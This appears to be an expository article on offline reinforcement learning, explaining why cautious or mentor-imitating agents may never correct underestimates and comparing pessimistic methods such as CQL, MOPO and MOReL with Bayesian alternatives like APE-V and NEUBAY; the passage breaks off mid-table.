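# Conservative and mentor-imitating agents that never test their own world models

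## Why can an agent's own caution keep it from learning that it is wrong?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that learn from the results of their actions. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. In a medical example from *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), the state is a patient's vital signs and the action is a choice of treatment. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Many agents also have a world model, which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow each action, so the agent can compare courses of action without trying them.

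An agent ordinarily learns what an action is worth by trying it, but experimenting on patients can do serious harm. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes the usual alternative, offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a policy from a fixed set of records, such as the logs of a hospital's normal operations, with no new interaction during training. Situations and actions are "covered" if they occur often enough in those records for the agent to estimate what follows from them, and "uncovered" otherwise. The agent cannot change what is covered, because that depends on the choices of whoever made the decisions in the records.

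An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated reward can go badly wrong when it has little data on some actions. Jiang and Xie show why with a bandit, a decision problem with a fixed set of actions and no changing state. An action with few samples may look excellent by luck, and the agent will choose it over a good action with many samples. Their remedy is pessimism, which means computing a confidence interval for each action and picking the action whose interval has the highest lower end. As long as the intervals contain the true averages, the chosen action's true average falls short of the best action's by at most the gap between the best action's true average and the lower end of its interval. Lucky samples of other actions don't increase this bound. Offline methods such as CQL, MOPO and MOReL apply versions of this idea to larger problems.

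An agent can also be careful by relying on a mentor, which is a human or a trusted policy that picks the action when the agent asks. The agent can restrict itself to what the mentor has done before and defer to the mentor whenever it is in doubt.

Both kinds of agent avoid acting on the errors in their world models, so they may never observe the results that would expose those errors.

### Two models that agree about every action taken

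Suppose an agent considers two world models, M₁ and M₂. After t steps it has taken actions a₁ to aₜ and observed results o₁ to oₜ. The posterior ratio is how much more it believes M₁ than M₂ after seeing those data, and Bayes' rule gives it as

P(M₁ | data) / P(M₂ | data) = [P(M₁) / P(M₂)] × [P₁(o₁ | a₁) / P₂(o₁ | a₁)] × … × [P₁(oₜ | aₜ) / P₂(oₜ | aₜ)]

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign to each result, given the action and everything that came before. The agent's own choices add no factor of their own, since it makes them on the basis of its history, whichever model is true.

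If the two models give the same probabilities for the results of every action the agent takes, each fraction after the first equals 1. An agent that starts out believing M₁ nine times as much as M₂ will still do so after a million steps. In *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Esponda and Pouzo (2026) write the rule in logarithms for a coin-flipping example, as the log of the prior ratio plus one term for each observation. Where the models agree, every one of those terms is zero, so more observations don't change the ratio. The models may disagree strongly about some other action, but the agent would have to take that action, or watch someone else take it, for the disagreement to affect its beliefs.

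### Two actions, two mistakes

Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B. It knows that A gives an average reward of 0.5. B gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the agent's initial belief about B carries as much weight as ten observations. At each step, the agent takes the action with the higher estimated average reward.

In the first case B truly pays 0.3 on average, but the agent believes 0.8, as if it had already seen eight successes in ten tries. So it takes B. After n tries with average results its estimate is (8 + 0.3n) / (10 + n), which comes down to exactly 0.5 at the fifteenth try and to about 0.49 at the sixteenth. The agent goes back to A. The mistake has cost it 0.2 a step for sixteen steps, 3.2 in all, and then it is over. (The estimate is still too high, but the remaining error no longer affects what the agent does.)

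If the numbers are swapped, B pays 0.8 but the agent believes it pays 0.3. The agent therefore always takes A, which pays 0.5. A's results give it no information about B, so its estimate for B stays at 0.3 and it loses 0.3 a step. By the eleventh step it has lost more than the first agent ever will. Seven tries of B with average results would have raised the estimate above 0.5.

Acting on an overestimate produces the results that correct it. Avoiding an action because of an underestimate produces no results, so the underestimate survives.

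Neither agent in this example is pessimistic; each goes by its best guess. More beliefs can trap a pessimistic agent. Suppose an agent's initial belief about B is equivalent to having seen six successes in ten tries. Its best guess is 0.6, which beats A. But the standard deviation of that belief is about 0.15, so an agent that values B at one standard deviation below its best guess puts it at 0.45 and stays with A, even though it expects B to be better. It avoids B because of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data could remove, but it never gets those data because it never tries B. Its records would look the same if B's true success rate were 0.1 and avoiding B were right. A mentor helps here only if the mentor sometimes takes B.

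This depends on A's results giving no information about B. If the agent knew that the two payoffs add up to 1.3, it could learn that A pays 0.5 and infer that B pays 0.8 without trying it. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when such background knowledge keeps a "greedy" agent, one that always takes the action with the best current estimate and never explores on purpose, from getting stuck on a worse action. They assume realizability, which means that the true reward function is among those the agent considers. Their analysis centres on decoys. A decoy is a false reward function that ranks a suboptimal action as best but is correct about what that action pays. For example, "A pays 0.5, B pays 0.3" is a decoy when A really pays 0.5 and B really pays 0.8.

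When the set of candidate functions is finite and the true function has no decoy among them, the greedy agent's total expected loss grows only logarithmically with time. If the true function does have a decoy in the set, an agent that starts with one sample of each action has some positive probability of settling on the decoy's action and never leaving it. Slivkins and colleagues note that this probability may be very small, so the theorem doesn't show that most agents get stuck. Decoys are common, though, and in several standard families of bandits, including those with linear or polynomial rewards, the greedy agent can get stuck this way on almost every instance. It does better when a linear rule ties rewards together across sufficiently varied situations, because what it learns in one situation then carries over to the next.

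### Hot stoves and self-confirming beliefs

Economists and researchers who study organisations had found the same asymmetry in people. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which jumps on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones as well. Firms and individuals often seem averse to risk and resistant to change. Denrell and March showed that simply repeating what has worked can produce this pattern, because it biases a learner against alternatives that at first seem worse than they are, particularly risky and new ones. Learning more slowly or remembering less reliably weakens the bias, but also makes the learner persist longer with alternatives that really are poor.

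Even partial avoidance can bias an agent's beliefs. In an example from Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2020), a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more; if it is negative, only one more. A first average of +1 shrinks, in expectation, to 1/6 after the new draws, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Across many learners, the mean final average is −0.141 instead of zero, and about 59 per cent of learners end up below zero. Bayesian learners, who allow for sample size, avoid this bias on average. But Denrell proves that when payoffs and prior are both normal, and the learner samples more after a good start, more than half of Bayesian learners still finish with a belief below the prior mean.

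The idea also appears in game theory. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) define an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The beliefs may still be wrong about what opponents would do in situations that never come up, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires them to be right there too. The players can repeat the game any number of times without observing anything that contradicts their beliefs.

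Fudenberg and Levine (2009) point out in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* that a government that wrongly favours a new policy will adopt it, see it fail and drop it, but a government that wrongly rejects a policy generates no data about it. In one of their models, a policy maker keeps inflation high because it falsely believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment, and it gets a payoff of 1 when it could have got 3.

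Fudenberg and Levine also supply the most serious qualification to the two-action example, in which the agent considered only its next reward. An agent that cares about the future has a reason to try B even when it expects to lose by doing so, because if B turns out to be better than expected, the agent can collect the higher reward many times. They simulated this with one option known to yield 0 and a new one that the agent believes yields −0.2 but that truly yields 0.2. They measured the share of time the agent spends on the right option, with later periods counting for less. When each period counts half as much as the one before, the agent never experiments, so the share is zero. When each counts nine-tenths as much, the share rises to 0.51. But if the agent believes the new option yields −0.5 and it truly yields 0.5, the share is zero even for the more patient agent. In the reverse cases,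 where the agent overestimates the new option, it always discovers its mistake eventually, though it can lose a considerable amount first.

So a patient agent may get out of the trap, but caution can keep it there. *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2017) shows how. Its decision maker cares about the future to some degree but dislikes not knowing the probabilities it faces. At the extreme of this dislike, it is fully pessimistic and rates each action by the worst model it still considers possible. In one of the paper's examples, a third of the balls in an urn are black and the rest are green or yellow in unknown proportion. The decision maker bets on a colour and learns only whether the bet won. A worst-case bettor chooses black, because black is certain to win a third of the time, while either of the other colours might never win. When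 it loses, it doesn't learn whether the ball was green or yellow. If two-thirds of the balls are green, this bettor wins half as often as it could and has no way of finding out.

Battigalli and colleagues call such situations "certainty traps". They prove that, with probability one, the agent's actions and beliefs converge to a pair in which the action is best given the beliefs, and the beliefs put all their weight on models that are correct about that action. The agent's beliefs about other actions can still be wrong.

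### Too little data, or the wrong set of models

In the examples so far, the truth could have been among the possibilities the agent considered, and the agent only lacked the data to identify it. A few tries of B, or a few bets on green, would have supplied that data. Misspecification is a different problem, in which none of the models the agent considers is true. Esponda and Pouzo stress this distinction, and note that a player in a self-confirming equilibrium may have a correct model of the game and be wrong only about moves that nobody makes.

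Their coin example shows what misspecification does when data are plentiful. The coin is fair, but the agent considers only four chances of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With enough flips it becomes almost certain of 0.6, which fits best. If it considers only 0.25 and 0.75, which fit a fair coin equally badly, the posterior ratio never settles, and the agent keeps swinging between near-certainty in one and in the other. More flips can't fix either problem, because the agent needs a different set of models. This differs from the case of two models that agree about every action taken, where the ratio stays constant and the agent needs different data.

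A cautious agent can predict the results of its own actions correctly and never discover that its set of models excludes the true one. Suppose action B gives a reward of 0.8, but every model the agent considers assigns 0.5 to action A and 0.3 or less to B. The agent's predictions about A are correct. It never takes B, so it never sees a result that contradicts its models and has no reason to suspect that the set is too small. The convergence theorem of Battigalli and colleagues allows for this. It does not require the decision maker to consider the true model, only some model that gives the same predictions for the strategy the decision maker follows.

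## How do CQL, MOPO and MOReL keep an agent near its data?

In the two-action example, the agent corrected an overestimate by acting on it. Offline training doesn't allow this, because the agent works out its whole policy from the records before it takes any action.

Optimisation makes this worse. Estimates for uncovered actions can be too high or too low, and a policy that maximises estimated value favours the ones that are too high. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. The best action always gives a reward of 0.5 and makes up most of the records. Every other action appears rarely, and gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If ten of these were each tried once, there would be about a 94 per cent chance that at least one gave 1. A learner that picks the action with the highest average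 recorded reward would then choose one whose expected reward is 0.25.

When decisions follow one another, the errors also spread. Many methods learn a Q-function, written Q(s, a), which estimates the value of taking action a in state s. From a recorded step, in which the agent took a in s, received reward r and arrived in s′, they compute a target

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

and move Q(s, a) towards it. Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a′ is the action that the policy now being trained would take in s′. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point to the mismatch in this procedure. The records contain only actions of the behaviour policy, meaning whoever or whatever made the recorded decisions, while a′ comes from the new policy. If Q is too high at an unrecorded a′, the error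 passes into the target, then into Q(s, a), and from there to earlier states.

On D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Soft actor-critic, a standard method for agents that can gather their own data, scored −4.3 when trained only on the records of a half-trained running robot, whereas copying the recorded actions scored 36.1.

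A learned world model has the same weakness. The policy improves inside the model by exploiting the model's errors, which researchers call model exploitation. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to recorded data and trained a policy inside it with no safeguard. For three of four simulated robots, the policy's performance in the simulator that had produced the data could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement.

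CQL, MOPO and MOReL, all from 2020, make the agent pessimistic about what its data don't support. CQL changes the value estimates, MOPO changes the rewards, and MOReL changes the predicted consequences of an action.

### CQL: lower the values of actions the policy favours

CQL, short for conservative Q-learning, has no world model. It trains a Q-function in the usual way but adds a penalty. Each round goes as follows:

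1. Move Q(s, a) for the recorded steps towards their targets.
2. In the same update, lower Q for the actions that currently have the highest values in each recorded state, and raise it for the actions in the records.
3. Shift the policy towards actions with high Q, and start again.

In the version that Kumar and colleagues test most, steps 1 and 2 together minimise

α × average of [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ] + ½ × average of [ Q(s, recorded action) − target ]²

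The expression log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) is a smooth approximation of the largest Q-value in state s, so reducing it mainly lowers the Q-values of the actions that look best. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

A simpler case shows how large the adjustment is. Suppose there is one state and one decision, and the penalty lowers each action in proportion to μ(a), the policy's probability of taking it. If β(a) is the action's share of the records, setting the derivative to zero gives

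Q(a) = average recorded reward of a − α [ μ(a)/β(a) − 1 ]

If the policy takes an action exactly as often as it appears in the records, the action's estimate stays the same. If the policy takes it five times as often, the estimate falls by 4α, and if half as often, the estimate rises by α/2. The deduction grows without limit as the action's share of the records approaches zero.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large enough α keeps the policy's average value under this Q-function at or below its true value in every recorded state. Because the bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, the values of single actions can still be too high, especially for actions that are common in the records. The proof also assumes that every action was recorded at least once in every recorded state, so it doesn't directly apply to an action nobody ever took. Another theorem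 limits how much worse the new policy can be than the behaviour policy, and this limit tightens as the number of records per state grows.

CQL's early results were strongest on mixed data. On a walking robot task with data from both a random and an expert policy, it scored 91.1, while the best other offline method in the comparison scored 2.7. On the video game Breakout, with one per cent of another agent's recorded play, it scored 61.1 points, against 11.0 for the next best method. On one task that involved moving an object with a robotic hand, using data from human demonstrations, no method scored above 0.4.

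Later work has tried to make the value estimates less pessimistic. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) replace the one-step target with one that uses several consecutive recorded steps. This keeps the estimates closer to the behaviour policy's true values. Kim and Oh report consistently higher D4RL scores than single-step methods achieve.

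### MOPO: charge the agent for model error

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, wanted an agent that could leave its data when the expected gain justified the risk. Their method trains an ensemble of neural networks on the records. Each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward. The agent then simulates short runs in this model, starting from recorded states, and improves its policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps. Before it uses a simulated reward, it subtracts a penalty:

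penalised reward = predicted reward − λ u(s, a)

where u(s, a) estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ is the penalty weight.

The argument for this formula assumes an ideal u that is never smaller than the distance between the model's predicted distribution of next states and the true one. At each step, a wrong prediction can distort the estimated return by at most that distance times the largest value a next state could have. The sum of these distortions over a run limits how far the model's estimate of a policy's return can exceed the true return. If λ is large enough to offset that sum, the penalised return is never above the true return, so the agent can safely maximise it.

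Yu and colleagues then prove that the learned policy's true return is at least that of any other policy π, minus 2λ times the total error estimate that π would accumulate in the model. The behaviour policy should accumulate little error because the model learned from its data. The learned policy should therefore do about as well as the behaviour policy, or better. A policy that leaves the data can still be chosen if its extra reward outweighs the penalty.

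The λ in the proof can be large. If rewards go up to 1 and γ is 0.99, one version of the theory sets λ at 99, so a model error of 0.01 would reduce the reward at that step by 0.99. Yu and colleagues instead treat λ as a setting for the user to tune.

Yu and colleagues also have no ideal u, so in practice they use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. They acknowledge that this "lacks theoretical guarantees". A predicted standard deviation is one network's estimate of how variable an outcome is, whereas ensemble disagreement compares the networks' predictions with one another. That estimate can be too small where the network has seen no data. Yu and colleagues meant it to reflect both epistemic uncertainty and ordinary randomness, but it may miss the epistemic uncertainty.

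MOPO went beyond its data in experiments. The MOPO paper took records of a simulated robot running, relabelled them with rewards for jumping, and trained a policy on them. The best recorded run scored 1,808.6 under the new rewards, and MOPO's policy averaged 4,016.6. The same kind of model-based learner without MOPO's penalty averaged 2,971.4.

MOPO did much worse on some data that already contained expert behaviour. On a mixture of expert and weaker runs of a one-legged hopping robot, it scored 23.7, while copying the records scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes MOPO among its candidate algorithms and notes that it often fails to recover expert performance present in the data.

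### MOReL: end the run where the models disagree

MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. In the ideal version, a pair is known if the agent can guarantee that its model's prediction for it is accurate to within a set tolerance. A pair without that guarantee is unknown, even if the prediction is accurate.

No such guarantee is available for neural networks, so Kidambi and colleagues use ensemble disagreement. They train four networks on the same records, with different starting weights and the data in different orders, and compute

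disagreement(s, a) = largest distance between any two networks' predictions of the next state

If this exceeds a threshold, the pair counts as unknown. The agent then plans in an altered model with an extra state, HALT. Known pairs still lead where the learned model predicts, but unknown pairs lead to HALT. The agent can't leave HALT and receives a reward of −κ at every later step. If κ is 1 and γ is 0.99, arriving in HALT is worth −100.

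Kidambi and colleagues prove that, for the ideal detector, a policy's value in the altered model can't exceed its true value by more than a margin. The margin depends on the tolerance and on errors in the estimated starting states. With unlimited data and perfect planning, the shortfall from the best policy depends on how soon that policy would enter unknown territory. If it first does so after T steps, the bound on the shortfall is

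2 R γᵀ / (1 − γ)

where R is the largest reward in absolute size. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, an optimal policy that stays on known ground for 500 steps gives a bound of about 1.3, when returns can range from −100 to 100. One that leaves after 10 steps gives a bound of about 181, which guarantees almost nothing. The fault isn't peculiar to MOReL. Kidambi and colleagues also construct problems in which every offline method must lose nearly as much as their general bound allows, because the records lack the information it would need.

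MOPO's gradual penalty and MOReL's hard threshold can lead to different plans. Yu and colleagues point out that a MOPO agent may take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, while MOReL ends the simulated run at the first unknown state-action pair. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MOReL's altered model as similar to MOPO's, with early termination added, and puts both methods in a single framework that can combine them. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper known for training agents on deliberately wrong rewards, points out that the theory of both methods assumes the reward function is known.

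Kidambi and colleagues reported average scores over twelve D4RL datasets of 64.4 for MOReL, 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO. Policies trained with MOReL improved steadily, while those trained without its protection collapsed. The MOReL policies' value in the altered model never rose far above their real performance.

### One uncovered action, three treatments

Suppose an agent faces the same choice at every step. Action A is well covered by the data and gives a reward of 0.6. Action B is not covered, and the agent's models predict a reward of 1.0. To compare the methods, suppose MOPO also uses ensemble disagreement as its error estimate, with a penalty weight of 2. Let MOReL's disagreement threshold be 0.1, its κ be 1 and the discount factor γ be 0.9, and suppose the ensemble's networks agree perfectly about A.

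| Method | Disagreement about B is 0.4 | Disagreement about B is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | B scores 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 a step, so the agent takes A | B scores 1.0 − 0.04 = 0.96 a step, so the agent takes B |
| MOReL | B leads to HALT and is worth −8 in total, against 6 for A, so the agent takes A | B keeps its full predicted reward and is worth 10 in total, against 6 for A, so the agent takes B |
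| CQL | Training lowers B, so the agent takes A | The same, because CQL doesn't use disagreement |

The −8 comes from one reward of 1.0 followed by −1 at every later step, which adds up to −9 after discounting.

CQL reaches its answer by training. Take a one-step version of the choice, in which all the records are of A, B starts at 1.0 and α is 1. Each update lowers B, and no record of B pulls it back up. With updates of size 0.1, B falls to 0.78 after four of them, while A, which the penalty raises, reaches 0.79. A then drifts back towards 0.6 as B drops out of contention. (This treats each action's value as a separate number. In a neural network, B's value would also move with those of similar recorded actions.)

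None of these calculations uses B's true reward. If it is 0.1, MOPO and MOReL get 0.5 less reward per step than they could when the networks agree. If it is 1.0, CQL gets 0.4 less per step than it could, and so do the other two when the networks disagree. The networks learned from the same records and may extrapolate in the same way, so they may agree even when they are wrong. A heavier penalty doesn't easily fix this, because MOPO would need a weight above 20 to reject B at a disagreement of 0.02, and that would also subtract more than 0.4 from the estimated reward of any covered action with the same disagreement.

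### What a pessimistic learner can match

Pessimism has a theoretical justification that holds even when the records don't cover every state and action. It depends on how often a policy π would meet each state-action pair, divided by how often that pair appears in the data. If π would spend 20 per cent of its time on a pair that makes up 2 per cent of the records, the ratio is 10. The largest ratio is π's concentrability coefficient, C. If π ever uses a pair with no records, C is infinite.

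Older guarantees usually needed a finite C for every possible policy, which means that the records must include even foolish actions. Single-policy coverage asks for it only for one policy that is worth matching. For bandits, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound falls short of a covered action by an amount of the order of

√( C log(2NK) / N )

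where N is the number of records and K the number of actions. If a good action makes up a tenth of 10,000 records, C is 10, and in effect its own 1,000 records determine the bound. A thousand other actions with hardly any records would affect it only through the logarithm.

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, extend the idea to world models of any kind. Their agent keeps the models that fit the records well, scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest score. If the true model is among those kept, no policy's score is above its true value. If the records also cover a policy π, the kept models must all predict well wherever π goes, so they nearly agree about π's value, and π's score is close to its true value. The chosen policy scores at least as high as π, and its true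 value is at least its score, so it is nearly as good as π or better.

This works for every covered policy at once, including policies that depend on the whole history. The remaining models don't have to agree about what happens elsewhere, so the agent can have its guarantee even if two of them predict opposite results for an uncovered action. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) ranks the common coverage conditions and calls coverage of a single optimal policy arguably the weakest that still allows accurate learning of the optimal value.

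The guarantee is weak if the records cover only poor policies. Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on two datasets of equal size for a four-legged robot. Its return was 3,663 with records from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with records from a random one. The proof also assumes realizability, which means that the true model is in the set. If it isn't, the worst remaining model may still be too favourable, and the score is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. Steier lists offline learning under misspecification among the field's poorly understood problems.

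### Pessimism is not the only defensible rule

It would be natural to conclude that an offline agent must be pessimistic, but Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that this depends on how one compares methods. They study bandits with a fixed number nᵢ of records for each action, and a family of rules that pick the action with the highest

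average recorded reward + c/√nᵢ

A negative c makes the rule pessimistic, a positive c makes it optimistic, and zero makes it greedy. Each rule is judged by its largest expected shortfall over all problems with the same record counts, and it is minimax optimal if no other rule can reduce that shortfall by more than a constant factor. For every c in a broad range around zero, the rule is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The action with the fewest records limits all of these rules, because it might be the best action or a bad one that looks good.

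Whether the pessimistic or the optimistic rule does better depends on which actions the records cover. If they cover at least one good action and no bad ones, a pessimistic agent picks a good recorded action, while an optimistic agent picks a bad unrecorded one. If they cover only the bad actions, the optimistic agent picks a good action and the pessimistic agent picks a bad one. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can come within a constant factor of the best achievable result on every problem.

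This is consistent with the small case in which the greedy learner failed, because the two papers consider different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems where the records cover the best action well, and pessimism has a clear advantage there, while Xiao and colleagues also include problems in which the best action has hardly any records. The case for pessimism therefore rests largely on the belief that whoever produced the data was already doing something worth matching.

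That belief will often be reasonable. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, have plentiful records and the others have one each, the pessimistic rule has a better guarantee than the optimistic rule in at least 251 of the 252 possible selections. The optimistic rule's guarantee can be better only when the actions with plentiful records are exactly the five worst. With only two actions, the proven advantage disappears. Xiao and colleagues also show that pessimism is nearly optimal, and the other two rules aren't, when failures count for less on problems where the best action's value is hard to estimate. Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, infer from this that pessimism may have no special role in offline optimisation, though their own results confirm that it is effective for getting guarantees that improve with coverage.

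If the records are good enough, simpler rules can do better. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when the best action makes up more than half of the records, picking the most common action fails with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the amount of data. This rule imitates the records and ignores the rewards.

Uehara and Sun analyse a Bayesian agent that repeatedly draws a model from its posterior distribution and improves its policy a little inside that model. It needs no explicit penalty, but its guarantee holds on average over problems drawn from its prior, not in the worst case.

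### What training shows the agent, and what deployment would add

CQL, MOPO and MOReL all start from records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. CQL also evaluates unrecorded actions, but only with its own Q-function. MOPO and MOReL use learned models to generate simulated steps, possibly millions of them. These steps contain no information about the world beyond what the models learned from the records, so they are not evidence for one model over another.

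Kidambi and colleagues ran their policies in the real environment to score them, but kept the results away from the learning algorithm. Similarly, if an offline agent is used with a frozen policy, its logs may show that a prediction was wrong, but the agent won't change until someone retrains it.

If someone retrains the agent, the new records come from the actions its policy chose, so the asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates returns. Retraining can correct the agent that took B when B's true reward was 0.1, but not the one that wrongly rejected B. Chance can reduce this asymmetry by carrying the agent into unfamiliar states.

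Such logs are also a poor basis for judging a different policy. Jiang and Xie describe one standard technique, which weights each recorded run by how many times more likely the new policy would have been to produce it. If the deployed policy always picks the same action in a given state, the logs contain no runs that this technique can use to evaluate a policy that would act differently there. Some randomness helps, but over long runs the weights can become enormous. A new policy that is twice as likely to take the recorded action at each of twenty steps gives that run a weight of about a million. Operators of systems that make one decision at a time, such as recommendation systems, often add a little randomness so that the logs will be useful later.

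Yin and colleagues review a compromise called low-adaptive exploration, in which the agent gathers new data but changes its policy only a few times. This lets it collect data that a fixed policy would never produce, without the constant experimentation of ordinary online learning.

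## What does staying near the data cost?

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) uses a bandit with two actions, or arms, to measure what a pessimistic agent loses by avoiding actions its data doesn't cover.

### A bandit with one unseen arm

Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models on records from a bandit whose arm 0 gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The policy that produced the records always chose arm 0, so they contain nothing about arm 1. The models' estimates varied little for arm 0 and about ten times as much for arm 1. The researchers then trained agents on this ensemble and gave each one 100 pulls in test bandits where arm 1 was either worse or better than arm 0.

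The agents differed only in their penalty for uncertainty. As in MOPO, each agent trained on the predicted reward minus λ times a measure of uncertainty, in this case the ensemble's disagreement. With a large enough λ, the agent always chose arm 0, regardless of arm 1's true reward.

With λ at zero, the agent maximises its average return over all the models. Ni and colleagues call this agent Bayesian because it treats the ensemble as a sample from its posterior. Its policy also depends on earlier pulls and their results. Arm 1 was better in some of the models it trained on and worse in others, so the agent learned to try arm 1 for a while and then settle on one arm. In the tests, it did slightly worse than the penalised agent when arm 1 was the worse arm, and clearly better when arm 1 was the better one.

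A simplified version shows why the gain is larger than the loss. Suppose the agent tries arm 1 ten times and then takes the better arm for the other ninety pulls. If arm 1's average reward is 0.2, the agent loses 0.3 on each of the ten trial pulls, or 3 of the 50 it would have earned from arm 0 alone. If arm 1's average reward is 0.8, the agent gains 0.3 on all hundred pulls, or 30. This ignores the small chance that the agent picks the worse arm after the trial. The advantage shrinks if fewer pulls remain after the trial.

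The result also depends on the models disagreeing about arm 1. Since the records contain no information about that arm, the disagreement can only come from random differences in how the models were initialised and trained. If they had all predicted 0.3, the Bayesian agent would have had no reason to try arm 1 and would have stayed with arm 0, as the penalised agent did.

### Limited data as a hidden variable

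The idea behind the Bayesian agent comes from Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*. A fixed set of records usually fits many possible environments, which behave the same for the actions the records cover and differ elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues treat the identity of the true environment as a hidden variable, as if each episode (one run of the task from start to finish) took place in an environment drawn from the agent's posterior, without the agent being told which one. They call this an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). In a POMDP, the agent can't see everything that matters to its decision. Here, it can't see which environment it is in, and only because it lacks data.

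In such a problem, the agent should consider what has happened so far in the episode. One of their examples is a room with four doors, only one of them unlocked. A picture indicates which, but the agent learned to read such pictures from a limited set and sometimes gets one wrong. After misreading the picture, a policy that looks only at the current state tries a locked door, ends up in the same state, and keeps trying that door until the episode ends. A policy that remembers the failed attempt can try another door.

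Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy on average over the posterior needs only the current state and, for each possible environment M, the ratio

b(M) = P(M | records and episode so far) / P(M | records)

The ratio of b for one environment to b for another is the factor by which the episode has changed their posterior ratio. To change that ratio, the agent must take an action on which the two environments differ, and it has a reason to do so if the information is worth more than the expected loss from the action. Another theorem shows that in some problems the best policy without memory does far worse than the best policy with it.

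Their algorithm, APE-V, trains an ensemble of value functions and reweights them during an episode by how well each fits the results. In the four-door task, it often succeeded even when only one value function had identified the picture correctly. A pessimistic policy did poorly in such cases because a single mistaken value function could make the right door look bad. After training on records from 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79 per cent of new mazes and a pessimistic version solved 75 per cent. With 200 training mazes, the figures were 31 and 23 per cent. The improvement on D4RL was minor, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest this is because those records rarely leave the agent several clearly different possibilities to choose between.

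Ni and colleagues add a theoretical reason to average over models. Pessimistic guarantees depend on a coverage ratio, which here is the worst case, over all models, of a model's error where the policy goes divided by its error on the records. If one model is right about every recorded action but wrong about an unrecorded one that the policy takes, its error on the records is zero and the worst-case ratio is infinite. The Bayesian version averages both errors over the posterior before dividing, so it stays finite as long as some other model in the posterior makes errors on the records. Ni and colleagues use this to construct a problem in which the Bayesian policy beats the pessimistic one by a provable margin, though the theorem doesn't show how common such problems are.

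### NEUBAY: no penalty, but long simulated runs

Ni and colleagues extended their Bayesian agent from the bandit to simulated robots. The resulting method, NEUBAY, works as follows:

1. Train 100 world models on the records.
2. Pick a recorded moment, together with everything that came before it in that episode, and pick one model at random. Simulate onwards with that model for the whole run.
3. Stop when the episode ends or when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found anywhere in the records.
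4. Train a policy with memory on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps, with no penalty for disagreement.

MOReL also ends a simulated run where its models disagree, but it then charges the agent heavily. NEUBAY uses its own estimate of the value of continuing. After H simulated steps, the target for the first action is

r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r_H + γᴴ Q(end of the run)

The final Q is likely to be too high because no penalty lowers it. A longer run gives this error less weight. With γ at 0.99, 95 per cent of the error remains after five steps, 53 per cent after 64 and less than 1 per cent after 512. The simulated rewards also contain errors, which build up as the run gets longer. NEUBAY limits these with the stopping rule and layer normalisation, a standard rescaling inside each network that restricts how far a predicted state can move in one step.

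Most methods with a world model simulate between 1 and 20 steps. In most of the tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of NEUBAY's simulated runs lasted at least 64 steps, and in some tasks at least 512. When Ni and colleagues stopped runs earlier, at the 99th percentile of recorded disagreement, the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 45.1. At the 90th percentile, it fell to 22.5, and the agent's value estimates were far above its real returns.

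Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. The table compares its average scores with those of the best pessimistic method that uses a world model.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots, D4RL | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running robots, NeoRL | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
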